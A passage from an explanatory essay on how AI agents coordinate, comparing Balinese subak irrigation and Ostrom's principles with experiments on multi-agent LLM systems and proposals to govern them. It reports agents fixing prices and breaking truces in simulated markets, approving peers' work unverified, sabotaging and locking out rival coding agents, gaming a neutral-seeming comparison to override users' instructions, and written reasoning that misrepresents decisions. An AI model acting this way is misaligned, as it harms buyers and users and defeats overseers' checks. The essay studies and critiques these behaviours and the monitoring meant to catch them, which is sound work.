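On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents limited to short answers averaged 43.9% correct across runs, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent with the same model and no such limits. The population's best run went from 15.9% to 57.0%.

The simulated subaks that copied their most successful neighbour improved in a similar way, as good habits spread and bad ones died out. Real farmers, however, judged their methods by the harvests in their own fields, which they depended on for food, while the agents in the Harvard economy earn money only when an outside program approves the group's answer. Farmers could also change the arrangement itself by raising a fine, sharing water differently or splitting one schedule into two, whereas none of the trained agents can change the auction or the format of its messages.

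Farmers learned slowly because they couldn't replay a bad season, but they learned under the conditions they had to farm in. Agents can play thousands of simulated games in a few days, but they then depend on the real task resembling the game. Nobody has yet followed such a team through years of changing conditions.

### Agents with different owners

Balinese farmers reached agreements although their interests partly conflicted. Most of the results for trained agents, however, come from groups with one goal and, in effect, one owner. The Logger, the Miner and the Smith, for example, all learn to bid for the same total. If each belonged to a different company that wanted the most credit for itself, the Smith would have a reason to bid as little as possible, and the Logger would receive too little credit to learn what the Smith needs. The companies would also have to let a shared program replay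 their agents' decisions, which competitors are unlikely to accept.

Zou and colleagues assume that no agent tries to deceive the others. An agent with its own agenda could meet the test for commitment by sending the same false claim along two routes.

The fishing experiments come closest to a real conflict, because each company profits from its own catch. But the companies were copies of one model, and none had instructions to lie. A company could announce that it would hold back if the others did, wait for them to do so, and then send out every boat. The statements aren't promises, and the protocol doesn't penalize a company for going back on them. Chopra writes that his group's research also covers adversarial behaviour, but the 2025 paper assumes cooperative agents and leaves false statements to future work. Until someone tests how the protocol handles false statements, it is best suited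 to agents that would cooperate if they knew when to start.

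## When does coordination among AI agents harm outsiders, and what can correct it?

Agents that coordinate well harm outsiders when their shared gain is someone else's loss. Price-fixing is the clearest example. In Anthropic's pricing game, where up to eight sellers bought their goods at the same wholesale price of 10, the agents soon used a private channel to agree on minimum prices. One agent had already written in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

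### Why sellers can collude without talking

Suppose buyers want 100 units per round, always choose the cheapest seller and refuse to pay more than 14. If n sellers all charge 14, they share a profit of 400, so each earns 400/n. A seller that charges a penny less takes nearly the whole 400, but only once, because the others then cut their prices to 10 and nobody earns anything afterwards. If a seller values each round at w times the one before, keeping to the high price is worth

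(400/n) × (1 + w + w² + …) = (400/n) / (1 − w)

A group of n sellers can keep the price at 14 if each values the next round at least 1 − 1/n times as much as this one. That threshold is 50% for two sellers and 87.5% for eight. They can do this without an agreement, as long as each sees the others' prices and expects a price war if it undercuts them. Economists call this tacit collusion.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how easily collusion among AI agents breaks down. Most of the seller agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The competitive price in the table is the Nash equilibrium price of a single round.

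| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when sellers differed in patience or information, but not when they differed in model size. In that case, the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Five sellers failed to keep prices up, although in the simple game above five sellers can keep them up if they value the next round at 80% of this one. They probably struggled to find a common price, since coordination took longer with more sellers. Anthropic's results with larger groups suggest that a private channel can solve this problem, so having many sellers may protect buyers less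 than these figures imply.

The wording of an agent's instructions also affects prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, gave pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents one of two prompts that Fish and colleagues had written for an earlier experiment with GPT-4. Both prompts told the agent to maximize long-run profit, and neither asked it to cooperate. The first added a warning against undermining profitability, while the second pointed out that a lower price can sell more. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second. Fish and colleagues also inserted text expressing worry about price wars into agents' own notes, and the agents then charged more. This suggests that the prospect of retaliation helps keep prices up, as it does in the simple game.

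*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that most of this evidence comes from simulated markets. The survey also describes a test of whether models' written reasoning reveals collusion. The model that colluded most stated its cooperative intent openly, but its reasoning was an unreliable guide to its decisions. The model with the most reliable reasoning still charged more than the competitive price. An inspector therefore has to check prices as well as agents' written reasoning.

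Recent models also collude when they run a simulated business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. In a later test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could break US competition law, but later moved towards it anyway. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

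Customers gain when sellers break an agreement not to undercut each other, so the seller most likely to break it may be the best one to buy from. Training agents to keep their promises would help in most of the situations described so far, but it would also make cartels last longer.

### Bad habits that outlast their reward

If agents collude because they are rewarded for it, an obvious remedy is to remove the reward. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents that checked each other's work on short computer programs. The rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of its tests. The logs ran to between 2,000 and 24,000 characters, but agents could send only 200 characters in each of two rounds, so the only way to obey was to reject everything. However, agents earned 10 points for each correct verdict, which usually favoured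 accepting, and many pairs began to accept each other's work based on a summary.

Cahyono then told the agents that the rewards had stopped. Both agents still accepted in 56% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Pairs that had never received rewards never both accepted. An unexplained ten-point penalty for each unverified acceptance made no significant difference. An audit message that named the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's rate from 83% to 19%, but the other two models' rates stayed above 80%.

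Replacing one agent in the pair worked only when there was no reward. Without a reward, the newcomer rejected everything, although its partner still accepted most of the time. With the reward still in place, the pair returned to accepting each other's work within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, even though the newcomer ran on a different model. The two remedies that worked for all three models were erasing both agents' memories and removing the message limit so that the agents could follow the rule.

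This is a milder fault than price-fixing, because accepting a good summary is a reasonable response to a rule that was impossible to follow. Cahyono also studied only pairs that had formed the habit within ten rewarded rounds, so the results may overstate how persistent it is. Still, people who relied on these checks would have believed that someone had read the logs.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

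Agents can do damage in a conflict even if they gain nothing from it. Anthropic gave three copies of one model the same job of rewriting a program's server-side code, but told each to use a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model, for four hours each time, after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

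- truce, in which all the agents agreed on a way to stop;
- force, in which one agent locked the others out;
- withdrawal, in which all but one refused to continue;
- no settlement.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents apologized, removed the harmful code they had written and asked a person to step in.

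Mythos 5's 98% counts only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others and later reversed this. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action sooner. On a real server, the damage done before a truce could matter more than the truce.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by comparing how well the program performed in each language. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. The other two agents lost the comparison, conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

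At most one of the three instructions could succeed, so at least two users would be disappointed whatever the agents did. But nobody had asked for the fastest language. A company might prefer a slower one that its staff can maintain, and the contest could not take that into account. The agents also had no authority to give up their users' claims. By settling their conflict with a contest, they took the decision away from the people it belonged to. They could have stopped and asked, as agents in many of the other truces did.

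### Noticing a source that lies

Agents may also harm their users by believing one another too easily. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout described part of the situation, and their reports overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. Nobody warned the agent, but it could notice that that scout kept contradicting the others.

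Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85% as one scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the models with a policy that trusts every report and one that ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy. The test is fairly easy because only one scout lied and three honest ones could expose it. If several scouts had told the same lie, counting contradictions could have led the agent to distrust the honest one.

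Making agents more sceptical of everyone would help them resist the lying scout, but it isn't a solution either, because they would also dismiss a lone colleague who was right. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, groups already gave too little weight to facts that only one member knew, and chose the wrong job candidate as a result.

People rely on institutions to tell these cases apart. Courts give less weight to a witness who has something to gain, and a seller who cheats loses customers. Anthropic points out that an agent today has no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to.

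### Ostrom's principles and the subaks

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries. She identified eight principles common to the arrangements that lasted. The subak rules that Brooks and colleagues describe fit most of these principles well.

| Principle | In the subaks |
|---|---|
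| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Members farm land that draws on the same water |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Planting dates differ between valleys and years |
| Users help to change the rules | Members elect leaders and decide at meetings |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Neighbours can see each other's fields and canals |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Fines come first, then loss of water or expulsion |
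| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Subak and temple meetings; priests at the Temple of the Crater Lake arbitrate |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organize | Officials overrode it in the 1970s |
| Small groups nested within larger ones | Farmers belong to subaks, and subaks to temple networks |

The subaks' biggest failure came from a breach of the seventh principle, the one they could not secure themselves. The first principle has also weakened, because hotels that belong to no subak now take much of the island's water.

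These principles explain how a group sustains cooperation, but that cooperation can harm outsiders. A cartel with clear membership, sensible quotas, careful monitoring and growing penalties would satisfy most of them. Only the seventh gives outsiders a say, since a government can refuse to recognize a group's right to organize. Officials were wrong to refuse rice farmers that right, but most governments deliberately refuse it to sellers who fix prices.

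### Agents that can be copied, renamed or restarted

Some of Ostrom's principles should be easier for AI agents to follow than for farmers. Software can record everything an agent does, so monitoring takes little effort, and a program can settle a simple dispute in seconds. Agents can also work in nested groups, as coding agents already do under several levels of planners.

The principles that depend on identifying participants transfer badly to AI agents. Suppose five agents with different owners share a catch of 50 tonnes equally, so that each gets 10. If one owner registers four more copies, nine agents get about 5.6 tonnes each, and that owner takes almost 28. The copies can also give the owner extra votes on the rules. Shares and votes must therefore belong to owners, or to another unit that nobody can easily multiply.

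Penalties that grow with each offense fail for a similar reason. A farmer who steals water can't move his field, so his record stays with him, but an agent that returns under a new name may face only a first warning every time. Requiring a deposit can solve this if the deposit is larger than what an agent could gain by cheating before anyone catches it.

In Cahyono's experiment, restarting both agents with their memories erased ended the bad habit at once. But an owner could also use a restart to erase what an agent had learned from a fine, so the fine has to cost the owner something.

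Subaks also have sources of discipline that are harder to copy. Brooks and colleagues write that farmers spend a great deal of time and money on offerings and temple rites, and that such rituals can reduce the need for costly enforcement. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents may lack reliable equivalents of conscience, emotion and concern for reputation, so their institutions should rely entirely on formal penalties. Anthropic's results suggest that this goes slightly too far. No one threatened the Mythos 5 agents with penalties, yet nearly all their conflicts over the codebase ended in a truce. Good dispositions help when agents have no strong reason to fight, but they are probably not enough when harming outsiders serves the agents' goal, as in a cartel.

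### Penalties from outside the agents

Pierucci and colleagues propose to control groups of agents with a public set of rules that a program enforces, whatever the agents' own goals are. They borrow Ostrom and Sue Crawford's distinction between a norm, which specifies who must do what and when, and a rule, which also specifies what happens if they don't. By this definition, an instruction in an agent's prompt is only a norm until someone attaches a penalty and can impose it.

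The rules form what they call a governance graph, a map of the standings an agent can have and of what moves it from one to another. In one version, an agent is active, warned, fined or suspended, and it can earn its way back. One program looks for violations in public data, a second applies the penalties, and a permanent log records both. For agents that care only about profit, the penalties deter collusion if

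p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

where p is the chance of catching it and S is the size of the penalty. If collusion earns 100 extra per round and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least 400.

In *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea. Two firms sold two goods and chose how much of each to produce. Left alone, such firms often divide the market, each taking over one good. The researchers used three models, separately and in mixed pairs, and did 90 runs under each set of rules.

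| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| A written ban in each agent's prompt | 44.4% |
| Monitoring with penalties | 5.6% |

The written ban had little effect. With penalties, severe collusion almost disappeared, and average collusion fell for all three models and all three mixed pairs. The penalties were harsh, with each fine taking between 35% and 100% of a firm's profit for the round. The agents didn't comply just from reading the rules, so the program had to keep enforcing them. It imposed 427 fines, almost five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

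The test has a weakness that also appeared in Bali. The researchers measured collusion by the same two signs the program looked for, concentrated markets and specialized firms. Agents that learned to avoid these signs would score well even if they kept prices high another way. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines may account for part of that, so the fall doesn't show how much buyers gained. The firms also couldn't communicate with each other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and they want to test larger markets and firms that communicate.

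Garra's results from a different market support the main finding. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging sellers for expected damages brought prices close to that level. In theory, damages work better than a fixed fine because they grow with the overcharge, so even a cartel that has accepted the risk of a penalty has a reason to moderate its prices.

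Adding a third seller that set its prices at random had the strongest effect. The other two then charged less than the competitive level for such a market. Keppo and colleagues likewise found that sellers collude less when they differ in how they think. However, somebody would have to run the random seller, perhaps at a loss, and cleverer agents might learn to ignore it.

Pierucci and colleagues also claim that such rules are easier to check than agents are, because 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs that might behave badly together, while the rules need checking only once. That seems too optimistic, since the rules would need fresh checks whenever the agents or the market changed. A penalty that outweighs the gain from collusion in one market may be too small in another, and each new kind of agent may find a new loophole.

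### Many limited agents

Another proposal is to limit what each agent can do. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for building capable systems from many narrow agents instead of one general agent. Each would have a defined task, limited data and tools, and a record of what it sends to the others. An office assistant, for example, should not combine access to private files, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication, because a malicious web page could trick it into sending the files to a stranger. If three agents divide these powers, a person or program can check what passes between them.

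Hyland and colleagues expect narrow agents to be easier to test, monitor and replace. They also hope that separate ownership would spread power more widely than one general system would. They concede that useful and dangerous abilities can be hard to separate, that some tasks need a generalist, and that a group may behave in ways nobody could predict from its members. They argue for these views in a position paper and do not test them.

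The pricing experiments count against part of the argument, because even agents that could only set a price colluded. Limits on each agent reduce the harm it can do alone, but they do much less to prevent harm that arises from interactions between agents.

Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety*, which Pierucci and colleagues build on, starts from the possibility that very general abilities will first emerge from many specialized agents working together. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, it proposes markets that reward good behaviour, tamper-resistant records and a lasting cryptographic identity for every agent. Such an identity would make it harder for an agent to escape its record by changing its name, but one owner could still register a thousand agents unless each identity could also be traced to the owner.

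### Good coordination and good goals

Even agents that follow all their shared rules may have bad goals. The blog post *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* argues that advanced AI systems could get nearly all the benefits of teamwork without solving the problem of giving AI good goals. Copies of a model can supervise one another because none is much cleverer than the rest. Unrelated agents can use deposits, complete records, and proofs of which program each is running. These tools let an agent rely on a partner's behaviour, but they don't make the partner's goals good for anybody else.

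The cartels are a small-scale example, because better tools for making and checking promises would have helped the sellers at the buyers' expense. The post's author accepts that some coordination methods may also help make AI safe. For example, a regulator could hold deposits as easily as a trading partner could. The effect on outsiders depends on whether the rules protect them too, or only the agents' agreements.

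### Who answers for the result?

Harm that agents cause together is harder to investigate than harm caused by a single controller, because every owner may have given a lawful instruction. For example, a shopkeeper whose agent fixes prices may have told it only to maximize profit, and the company that made the model never set a price. Keppo and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official's warning of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

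Hyland and colleagues argue that dividing a system into narrow parts makes it easier to assign responsibility, because records show which part failed. This works for some harms, such as the dispute over the codebase, where a log could show which agent locked out the others. But when eight sellers each match a public price, no single step is a fault. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* makes the same point about trading, where one firm's records can't reveal whether several firms' agents are colluding. Detecting that collusion requires someone who can compare records across firms.

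One answer is to make owners pay for the overcharge, as in Garra's experiment, whether or not their agents agreed on anything. Owners would then have a reason to choose their agents' goals and wording carefully. But prices also rise together for innocent reasons, such as higher wholesale prices, so the authority needs a good estimate of what the competitive price would have been. Researchers can calculate that price in a simulation, but in a real market it is the kind of knowledge that Hayek doubted any central office could collect.

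An authority that sees every firm's records and can suspend any agent also brings back some of the dangers of central control. If it measures the wrong thing, every market it supervises suffers from the mistake, as every rice district did when officials in Bali counted only the harvest. The firms it supervises could also gain influence over it. Hyland and colleagues have a similar worry that the agent assigning work to all the others could become the powerful general system they want to avoid.

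The overseer in the market test had a much smaller role than a planner. It never told a firm what to produce, and it had to publish its rules and record every penalty. It also rejected 244 suspensions proposed by its rules program because the evidence had not persisted long enough. Such limits make errors easier to find and reverse, though the firms had no independent body to appeal to.

Hyland and colleagues suggest dividing oversight among several limited overseers that check one another and refer serious cases to people. That would reduce the damage from a single bad overseer, but Cahyono's agents were also meant to check one another, and they approved work they hadn't verified. Overseers need enough time and information to do the checks their rules require. It would also help if some of them answered to the people harmed by the coordination, such as buyers. Under Ostrom's third principle,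 people affected by the rules have a say in them, and in a market that should include buyers as well as sellers.
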